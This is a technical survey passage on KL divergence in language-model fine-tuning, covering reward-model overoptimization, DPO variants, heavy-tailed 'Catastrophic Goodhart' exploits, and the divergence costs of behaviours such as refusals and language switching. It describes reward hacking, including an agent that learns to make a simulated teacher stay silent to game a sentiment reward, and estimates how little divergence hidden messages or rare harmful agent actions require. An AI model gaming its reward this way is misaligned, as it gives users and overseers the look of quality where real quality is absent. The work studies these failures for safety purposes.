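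The proxy score is thus the better basis for comparing the two methods, while KL works well for comparing runs of one method that use the same reward model. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' results, PPO and GRPO ended well below the best reward available at their divergence. Part of that divergence must therefore have come from changes that earned little or no reward, and such changes may account for the additional nats.

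### Direct preference methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using three of these methods and seven penalty coefficients. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

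For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. In many of the 6.9B runs, especially those with more freedom to diverge, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, KL kept growing and the summaries got worse. Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, fitted about as well. These data therefore support a rise and fall on the square-root scale but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

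DPO, SLiC and IPO have losses that depend differently on the margin $m$, which is β times the difference between the log ratios of the better and the worse response in a training pair. DPO minimizes $-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC minimizes $\max(0,1-m)$, which stops falling once the margin reaches 1. IPO minimizes $(m-1)^2$, which rises again if the margin goes beyond 1. IPO generally ended at lower KL and overoptimized less, while SLiC behaved much like DPO. Penalizing margins that are too large may therefore limit overoptimization more than just removing the incentive to increase them.

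All three losses depend only on the difference between two log ratios, so the margin can grow while both responses become less likely. The lost probability has to go to responses that aren't in the data. Some of this shift seems necessary, because the win rate at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and only later declined.

The 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the optimized model hardly affects where the peak lies, because in direct methods the model's own log ratios serve as the reward model. A smaller model therefore also means a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models led to more overoptimization.

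### Ensembles and fresh labels

Averaging the scores of several reward models can delay the peak. Experiments since 2023, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, have found that ensembles reduce overoptimization, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. At the penalized optimum, if the proxy overrates a response by $\varepsilon$, the response's weight is multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. With β at 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its weight by 148, so even small errors matter when the penalty is weak. They prove that averaging $k$ reward models shrinks the resulting loss of true reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so using four times as many models would roughly halve the loss.

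The proof assumes that errors average to zero over many reward models, which is not true of shared biases. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models, for example, favoured long summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the smaller reward model scored it higher only 64% of the time and the larger one 66%. Averaging the two models would leave most of this bias in place.

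Collecting new comparisons during training addresses shared biases more directly, because people then judge the responses that the current reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that if training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. Gold reward then peaks at $k$ times the distance and $k^2$ times the KL, so with four rounds a peak at 10 nats would move to 160 nats. The estimate assumes that the fitted constants stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds, and it must fail if the rounds become too short.

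### Heavy-tailed errors

In every case so far, true quality fell after the model had moved a long way. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while moving almost no distance. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of scores above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-\lambda t}$ for every positive $\lambda$. Very high scores are still rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

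The proof constructs such a model. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. The average score goes up by at least about $c$, since those responses each score at least $t$. If the reference gave them a total probability of $q(t)$, the cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

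With a heavy tail, $-\log q(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost approaches zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t$ above 1. Scores above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in a thousand adds about 15 points to the average and requires only 0.02 nats of divergence. With a threshold of a million, the same gain takes 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, it would take 150 nats.

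True quality hardly changes, because at least 999 in 1,000 responses come from the old distribution. If true quality is light-tailed, the square-root bound limits its gain to 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and 0.02 standard deviations at 0.0003 nats. So the proxy score can rise without limit while true quality is no better than the starting model's. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the divergence is close to zero.

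The result shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might still improve true quality. They think the bad outcome is likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Once the average score is very high, the easiest way to raise it further without extra KL may be to make the rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary responses get worse.

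Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the optimum grow without bound. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiment. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, which fits the explanation that errors get worse further from the training data.

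Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy tails. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked close to a bell curve, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but random strings are a less realistic reference than text from a chat model.

Random sampling can miss extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best string scored only about 2.6 points above the average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain 0.026 points of reward. Selecting ordinary high-scoring responses would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

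These tests suggest that current reward models don't meet the theorem's condition, though they cover only two models, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the right-or-wrong marks used for mathematics and code, can't meet the condition. The risk is greater for rewards tied to real-world outcomes with no natural ceiling, such as profit, because such quantities often have heavy tails.

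## Which changes in behaviour can a few dozen nats pay for?

If the reference model does something in one response out of a thousand, a trained model can do it every time at a divergence of 6.9 nats. The final summarizers of Stiennon and colleagues diverged two to three times as much. The same comparison works for any property a response either has or lacks, such as being a refusal or in French, because the property's probabilities before and after training set a minimum on the divergence.

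### The cheapest way to change a property

Suppose responses with the property have a total probability of $p$ under the reference model and $q$ under the trained model. We can picture each model drawing a response in two steps, first settling whether it will have the property and then picking one response of that kind. The chain rule splits the divergence accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=d(q\,\|\,p)+q\,K_{\text{with}}+(1-q)\,K_{\text{without}},$$

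$$d(q\,\|\,p)=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

$K_{\text{with}}$ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over responses that have the property, and $K_{\text{without}}$ is the divergence over responses that lack it. Neither can be negative, so the total divergence is at least $d(q\,\|\,p)$. Making the property certain ($q=1$) therefore requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) proves the same minimum for any fixed rule that turns a model's output into a decision.

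A model attains the minimum KL if it keeps the reference's proportions within each group. Making the property certain means dropping every response that lacks it, which gives a KL of exactly $\log(1/p)$, as a fixed cutoff on scores did in the section on best-of-n. The result is the reference model conditioned on the property, and *disco* (2023), which presents a toolkit for controlling text generators, uses it as the distribution that meets such a requirement with the lowest KL. This conditioning is an example of the Bayesian updating described in the first section, with the property as the evidence.

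If only a given fraction of responses should have a property, the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model multiplies the probability of every response with that property by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Training with a KL penalty has an optimum of the same form if the reward is 1 for responses with the property and 0 for the rest. The factor is then $e^{1/\beta}$. With β at 0.1, this is about 22,000, which would raise the share of responses with the property from one in 1,000 to 96%.

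Requirements can also be combined. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the example of a model that should write only about science and mention a woman in half of its texts. If we assume that 5% of the reference model's texts are about science and 10% of those mention a woman, the first requirement takes 3.0 nats and the second another 0.5.

| Probability under the reference | Raise to 10% | Raise to 50% | Raise to 90% | Make certain |
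|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 20.7 |

The table lists how many nats each change in behaviour requires. The number grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer, because a behaviour that is 1,000 times rarer requires at most 6.9 more nats. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers moved 14 nats from its reference, which is enough to turn a behaviour that the reference showed once in 1.2 million responses into one that always occurs. The smaller one moved 18 nats, which is enough to do the same for a behaviour that occurred once in 66 million responses.

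These are minimums, and much of the divergence in a real run can come from changes within the two groups. A model that moved 18 nats may therefore have changed no single property by a factor close to 66 million.

### Refusals, languages, tone and format

A model needs little divergence to learn to refuse harmful requests, because base models already refuse them fairly often. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful prompts and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The base model refused 21% of the time and Meta's instruction-tuned version 98%. That change requires a divergence of at least 1.4 nats. A version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99% of the time, so preference training that started from such a model would need almost no divergence for refusals.

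Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found even higher rates in *Base LLMs refuse too*. Their three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models, a difference of 0.4 nats by the formula. Some of these base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts or instruction data in their pretraining text. Pythia 12B, an older model whose pretraining data is public, refused only 13% of the requests, and raising that to 90% would take 1.5 nats. But when its prompt began with a description of a helpful, polite assistant, it refused every harmful request without any further training, often by claiming it was unable to comply. A behaviour's starting probability therefore depends heavily on how the prompt frames the conversation.

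The true values are probably higher than these figures. A refusal rate of 21% can mean that the model refuses every request with a probability of 21%, or that it almost always refuses some requests and almost never refuses others. The formula gives the lowest possible average, which applies in the first case. If the model always refused 21 of the 100 prompts and refused the others once in 1,000 tries, making refusal certain would take 5.5 nats on average. Training also changes the wording of refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, the oldest base model Kissane and colleagues tested, often refused briefly and bluntly, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, and this difference adds to $K_{\text{with}}$.

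*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the small base model Qwen2.5-0.5B answered in the language of the prompt 94% of the time in Russian, 45% in English and 2% in Hindi, with an average of 65% over 15 languages. If we treat these scores as probabilities, training the model to always answer in the right language would move it 0.06 nats from its starting point on Russian prompts, 0.8 on English and 3.9 on Hindi. The average over the 15 languages is 0.63 nats, and Hindi alone accounts for two fifths of it.

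Chat models already do well when the prompt and the answer share a language. Command R scored 99% on such prompts in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024). It scored 74% when the prompt called for an answer in a different language, and raising that to 100% would take a shift of 0.3 nats. Making a model switch languages when the prompt doesn't ask for it takes a larger shift. If we assume that a model answers an ordinary English question in French once in a million times, making it always do so would take 13.8 nats.

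An average over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this for the loss of safe behaviour during fine-tuning, and the argument also applies to KL. A non-negative quantity with average $\mu$ can exceed a threshold $\tau$ on a share $\alpha$ of prompts as long as $\alpha\tau < \mu$. The average KL can therefore be 1 nat while 4.9% of prompts have more than 20 nats. On those prompts, that is enough for the trained model to always do something that the reference does once in 485 million responses. Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the share of prompts that exceed a threshold instead of limiting the average.

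The divergence needed to change tone is harder to estimate because the starting probabilities are mostly unknown. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) used the minimum-KL approach to make a pretrained model write text that a classifier would label "very positive", "very negative" or "clickbait". Assuming one text in 20 is very positive to begin with, making all of them very positive takes 3.0 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a positive mood, which is enough to make every continuation have a mood that the starting model produced once in 22,000. GPT-2 must have written cheerful text far more often than that. But their reward was graded, so training could keep making cheerful text more cheerful, and some of the divergence may have come from changes unrelated to mood.

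*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) starts from a model that, with the Qwen3 chat template, opens its response with a marked thinking block with a measured probability of 0.999. Skipping the block half of the time would require a divergence of at least 2.8 nats from the starting model, and never opening it would require at least 6.9. After fine-tuning, the measured divergence at that first token averaged 1.35 nats for the paper's own method and 2.44 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With the usual direction of KL, the trained models could have skipped the block on at most 28% of prompts with the paper's method and 45% with supervised fine-tuning. A measured divergence can therefore put an upper bound on a change in behaviour even if nobody has counted the behaviour itself.

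| Change | Before | After | Minimum cost (nats) | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests (Llama-3.1-8B) | 21% | 98% | 1.4 | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Refuse harmful requests (three base models) | 48% | 90% | 0.4 | *Base LLMs refuse too* |
| Answer Hindi prompts in Hindi (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 2% | 100% | 3.9 | *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* |
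| Answer English prompts in French | 1 in a million | 100% | 13.8 | assumed |
| Always write in a very positive tone | 5% | 100% | 3.0 | assumed |
| Skip the opening thinking block | 0.1% | 100% | 6.9 | *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* |
| Put every answer in a bulleted list | 1% | 100% | 4.6 | assumed |

### Breaking a habit

Removing a behaviour completely moves a model at least $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$ nats from the reference, where $p$ is the probability that the reference shows the behaviour. This is 6.9 nats for a behaviour that the reference shows 99.9% of the time, but only 0.01 nats for one that it shows 1% of the time.

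Removing a rare fault takes so little divergence that readers can't tell from a reported KL value whether training removed it. The estimate by Amini and colleagues, described in the first section, had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats with 512 samples, sixteen times the divergence needed to eliminate a 1% fault. A KL penalty also does little to stop a rare fault from becoming more common, as with the rare exploits that Kwa and colleagues describe. Going from one faulty response in a million to one in a hundred takes only 0.08 nats.

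Park studies how many nats it takes to reverse a preference, which he defines as bringing the favoured option's probability below 50%. This requires 0.51 nats if the model initially chooses that option 90% of the time, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. He presents these thresholds as a problem for companies that use a vendor's model for business decisions and sometimes need it to recommend the other option.

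Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production to find the source. He expected training to favour halting, the more cautious option. Each model answered each dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that bankruptcy was likely within months.

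| Model | Dilemmas where it initially favoured the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The last column gives reversals out of all combinations of pressure and dilemma in which the model initially favoured the cautious option. Pressure reversed the tuned Llama model's preference in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats and in none of the nine with thresholds above 1 nat.

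This way of predicting reversals could not distinguish between the two commercial models. Both chose the cautious option in all 50 neutral answers to every dilemma. Fifty identical answers are compatible with a true probability as low as 93%, so Park could say only that each threshold was at least 0.66 nats. Both models had this same lower limit, yet one reversed 15 times and the other once.

The formula gives the divergence between a model's decisions before and after a change, whatever causes the change. Park assumes that training limits how much divergence prompts can cause, and that prompts can't raise this limit. But the mathematics sets no such limit. A request to reply in French, for example, can change nearly every token. The experiment shows that the commercial models and the tuned Llama resist certain prompts in certain dilemmas, but it doesn't test how easily further training could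 reverse their preferences. If training can move a model by even 3 nats, it can produce a preference of 99.9%.

The two Llama models also show how little divergence it can take to create such preferences. The average probability of the cautious option rose from 49% in the base model to 89% in the tuned one, which requires a divergence of at least 0.36 nats. When Park asked the models to rank five groups by priority, the base model put customers first 8% of the time and the tuned model 42%, which requires at least 0.43 nats. Both figures exclude the divergence from learning to answer in the required form, because Park kept sampling the base model until he had enough valid answers.

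### Failures that remain after fine-tuning

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often models still make security mistakes after being trained against them. In one test, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret tokens. The safe version takes the same time whatever the tokens are, while a plain equality test can leak information through its running time. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the safe version, a sample of 2,000 completions typically contained no failures, but that is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 670. Distinguishing the rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand samples.

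Across the tests checked by direct counting, failure rates ranged from a few in 100,000 to about 3 in 100. On one benchmark task, the rate fell from 2.9% at an early fine-tuning checkpoint to 0.019% at a later one. This reduction by a factor of about 150 requires a divergence of at least 0.03 nats. Removing the remaining failures would require only another 0.0002 nats, so the size of the divergence doesn't explain why they persist. In reinforcement learning, a more likely obstacle is that the model has to produce a failure before the reward can penalise it, and at this rate it does so about once in 5,000 completions.

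One possible remedy is to bring out the bad behaviour before training against it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proves in a mathematical model that eliciting an antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing a benevolent persona alone. The result is a first-order comparison for small changes to the model.

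Reichherzer and colleagues also make failures more common, but they do so to estimate how often failures occur. They take the difference between the next-token log-probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models and use it to push the original model further away from the fine-tuned one. Once failures are common enough to count with little compute, they measure how fast the failure rate changes and extrapolate back to the real models. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count.

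The two-outcome formula helps the researchers choose how far to push the model. As failures become certain, the divergence from the original model levels off at $\log(1/p)$ plus a term for changes in which failures the model produces. For a failure that the original makes once in 100,000 completions, that is at least 11.5 nats. The researchers amplified six differently trained versions of the same model, and the failure rates roughly agreed at equal KL over about four orders of magnitude. The failures in that test were short expressions of a single form, so little of the divergence could come from other changes. They warn that in longer code, changes among the failures or among the other completions can distort the relation.

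### What stays out of reach

A random string of 128 bits has a probability of $2^{-128}$ if the reference model gives every such string the same probability. Making a model always write one particular string therefore requires a divergence of 89 nats, far more than that of the final summarizers. However, an average divergence of 18 nats would allow the model to write the string in 21% of its responses. If a behaviour has a very small probability $p$ under the reference model, the highest probability that a given divergence allows is a little over $\mathrm{KL}/\log(1/p)$, which stays above zero however rare the behaviour is.

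The number of nats needed also adds up when a response must meet many independent requirements. Suppose the first letters of 20 lines must spell out a given message, and the reference gives each required letter a probability of one in 20. Each line takes 3.0 nats, and the whole message takes 60. With 18 nats, a model could reliably get six of the letters right. Writing 20 sentences in French takes far fewer nats, because once the first sentence is in French the reference is likely to continue in French. A large visible change can therefore take few nats if one early choice makes the rest likely.

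A run may also fail to reach behaviours that its divergence would allow. Stiennon and colleagues sampled about a million responses per run, so a behaviour that occurs once in 66 million would probably never have appeared for the reward model to score. Reinforcement learning would have to reach it through more common behaviours that also earn reward. Supervised training can teach it directly, since its examples can contain text that the model would never have sampled.

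### How the divergence adds up over a conversation

The divergence over a conversation of several turns is, by the chain rule, the sum of the divergences of the model's own messages. The user's messages add nothing as long as users would reply to a given conversation in the same way whichever model wrote it. A model that diverges by 18 nats on each of 20 responses diverges by 360 nats in total. Spelling out the 128-bit string across five messages would take 17.7 nats per message.

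A small divergence per step can also matter in long tasks. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of a particular harmful action at each, has a 0.1% chance of taking that action at least once. A divergence of only 0.01 nats per step, or 10 nats in total, can raise the chance at each step to 0.16% and the chance over the whole task to 79%. Conditioning the model on the action happening somewhere in the task would make it certain with a total divergence of 6.9 nats, because conditioning can concentrate the change where it has the most effect.

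Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how much an agent's behaviour can change when its total divergence from the base model over a conversation is limited. They trained an agent to play a teacher, while the base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for positive replies from the student, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. They found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune, so they built the agent so that its divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation stayed within either 10 or 20 nats.

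With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the divergence, because Mixtral itself then gave further ones a high probability, so they added very little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. A limit of 10 nats was too small to allow the change in spacing, and the agent achieved silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

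A limit of 10 nats lets a model always do something that its reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are persistently silent even that often. They argue that a model trained to imitate people must give some probability to simple behaviours that people never show, because its data can't rule them out, and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. They prove a version of the claim for an idealized predictor that gives each pattern a prior probability of $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For that predictor, switching to a simple pattern uses at most about 0.69 nats per bit of additional program, however long the pattern continues. Real language models aren't such predictors, and the silence experiment supports only part of the argument, but the argument gives a reason why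 persistent silence can require far fewer nats than a random string.

In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agents' silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the per-token value. Multiplying the first response's divergence by the number of turns can overestimate that total, because later responses add much less if the first one establishes a pattern that the reference model would continue.

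## Where in a response does the divergence fall?

A divergence of 15 nats can come from a slight change at every token of a response or from a drastic change to its first few tokens. By the chain rule, the total is a sum of one term per token, so researchers can tell the two cases apart by looking at each term.

### Comparing two models on the same text

The method starts from a finished response. At each position, both models receive the prompt and the same preceding tokens, and each computes its probabilities for the next token. The researcher records how far apart the two distributions are. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a way of training reasoning models to be safe, averages the result at position $k$ as

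$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,b(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $b$ the base model and $D_k$ the set of responses that have a token at position $k$. If the trained model wrote the responses, we can recover the KL divergence by multiplying each average by the share of responses that reach position $k$ and adding up.

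Text from another source doesn't give the KL divergence, and it can miss habits that appear only in the trained model's own writing. It is still useful for other questions.

*ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with one tuned for reasoning with reinforcement learning, using text that neither had written. The text came from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected high-quality documents. The tuned model predicted most tokens only slightly better than the base model did, but it was much more confident at a few, such as "Therefore", "So" and the "boxed" that marks a final answer. The gap shrank once the base model had been through mid-training itself. The comparison shows where the tuned model is better at predicting documents.

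Even on the trained model's own text, a small divergence late in a response means only that the base model would continue the text similarly, not that it would have produced it. The preceding tokens already contain the trained model's choices. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", both models may continue in the same way, although the base model would seldom have written those words.

### Fifteen nats, spread out or concentrated

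Suppose a 300-token response has a divergence of 15 nats, spread evenly at 0.05 nats per token. If every token were an even choice between a plain word and a warm one, 0.05 nats would raise the probability of the warm word from 50% to about 66%. The expected number of warm words would rise from 150 to 197, while the reference model's count typically varies by about 9 by chance. The response as a whole would be unmistakably warmer, though no single word would reveal the change. At 0.05 nats per token, the trained model can't make a token certain unless the reference model already gave it a probability of at least 95%.

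All 15 nats could also fall in the first five tokens, at 3 nats each. That is enough for the trained model to always start with an opening that the reference writes once in 3.3 million responses. From the sixth token onwards, the trained model is identical to the reference. If the opening begins a refusal, the rest will be a refusal too, because that is how the reference continues such an opening. Every sentence may differ from what the reference would otherwise have written, even though 295 of the 300 positions show no divergence.

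If someone else supplies the first five tokens, the second model loses the whole effect of its training, assuming it matches the reference after any opening. The first model loses only 0.25 of its 15 nats.

### Swapping a few tokens in reasoning models

The most detailed measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. On responses written by the trained versions, the DAPO version's distribution was nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the SimpleRL version's at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, throughout the response.

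The changed positions don't belong to a fixed set of words. "The" was among the most common tokens at positions with a large shift, but the two models' predictions agreed at most of its occurrences. Numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. On average, shifts were largest at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In individual responses, though, large shifts could appear anywhere.

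To test whether these positions account for the gain in accuracy, the researchers let one model write and had the other choose the next token wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. After a fixed number of swaps, the first model finished alone. The test problems came from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The table gives the number of swaps that changed a token.

| Exam and recipe | Trained model's tokens put into base model's text | Base model's accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained model's text | Trained model's accuracy |
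|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 26% → under 8.3% |
| 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → under 8.5% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% → under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to add or remove the whole gain from SimpleRL, and swapping a few hundred did the same for DAPO. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single decision was responsible. The tokens substituted from the base model mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. In the 2025 SimpleRL test, the swaps pushed the trained model's accuracy slightly below the base model's, so part of the drop may come from mixing two models as well as from undoing the training.

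Swapping a small percentage of tokens is less of a shortcut than it seems, because both models have to run at every position to find where they disagree, and each swapped token affects everything the other model writes after it.

A shift concentrated in a few positions can still add up to many nats. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the KL divergence of each model from the average of the two and then averages the results. This measure cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so it gives almost the same value when a one-in-1,000 token becomes certain as when a one-in-a-million token does, although the KL divergence is twice as large in the second case. For small shifts, the Jensen–Shannon value is about a quarter of the KL. The paper counts a shift as large if its Jensen–Shannon value is above 0.1, which corresponds to a KL of roughly 0.4 nats. If each of the 280 swapped tokens contributed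 only 0.4 nats, they would add up to 112 nats, far more than the early summarizers moved in total.

### How much do the opening words recover?

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the KL divergence between trained and base models peaked within the first two tokens of a response and stayed small afterwards. They trained two base models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and measured the divergence on the trained models' responses. Training made one opening much more likely in each model. The probability of a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo, and that of "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. By the two-outcome formula in the previous section, these changes imply a divergence of at least 0.7 nats for Olmo and 1.2 nats for Qwen.

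The researchers then started the base models' responses with these two-token openings, without changing the prompt or the weights. The table compares the results with those of models trained directly from the same base models by reinforcement learning, again with verifiable rewards. The problems in MATH-500 and AMC are easier than those in AIME.

| Model and test | Base model | Base model with opening supplied | Trained model | Share of training gain recovered |
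|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 2023 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |

Supplying the opening every time moves Olmo's base model at least 2.0 nats from its usual behaviour, and Qwen's at least 3.2. This change of two or three nats nearly doubled Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500, but on the hardest problems Olmo got only half of the gain.

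Random openings didn't reliably help. Five random pairs of tokens gave Olmo between 27% and 42% on MATH-500, compared with 38% without an added opening. Longer answers don't explain the effect either, because some openings roughly doubled the length and still lowered accuracy. The position of "Okay" also mattered. Accuracy was about 70% when it started the first or second paragraph, but 30% or less when it started a later one.

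The effect comes from the model's earlier training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training, opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37%, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so the result may depend on such examples being in the data.

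In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the accuracy gain from training could be explained by a response's opening. They used 120 AIME problems and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, also trained with verifiable rewards. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from choices after the opening.

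Those later choices are hard to imitate. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response and the base model hardly ever does, but forcing "Wait" at fixed trigger points cut accuracy to 4.5%. About three quarters of the replacements in successful responses to problems the base model had always failed were ordinary changes of wording. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choice of token there accounted for much of the benefit.

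Divergence can peak at the opening while later choices still matter, because thousands of small terms can add up to more than a few large ones. If Qwen3-14B's opening accounts for 1.2 nats and the remaining 5,000 tokens average 0.001 nats each, the remainder contributes 5 nats, about four times as much as the opening. On a graph of the average divergence at each position, the opening would appear as a tall spike and the rest would look like zero.

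### How unlikely were the new tokens?

The size of a shift at one position also depends on how unlikely the new token was before training. In the two verifiable-reward models in *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO and SimpleRL, training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with a large shift, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. *Sparse but Critical* cautions that these unlikely tokens may still matter for accuracy, since DAPO, the stronger model, chose them more often.

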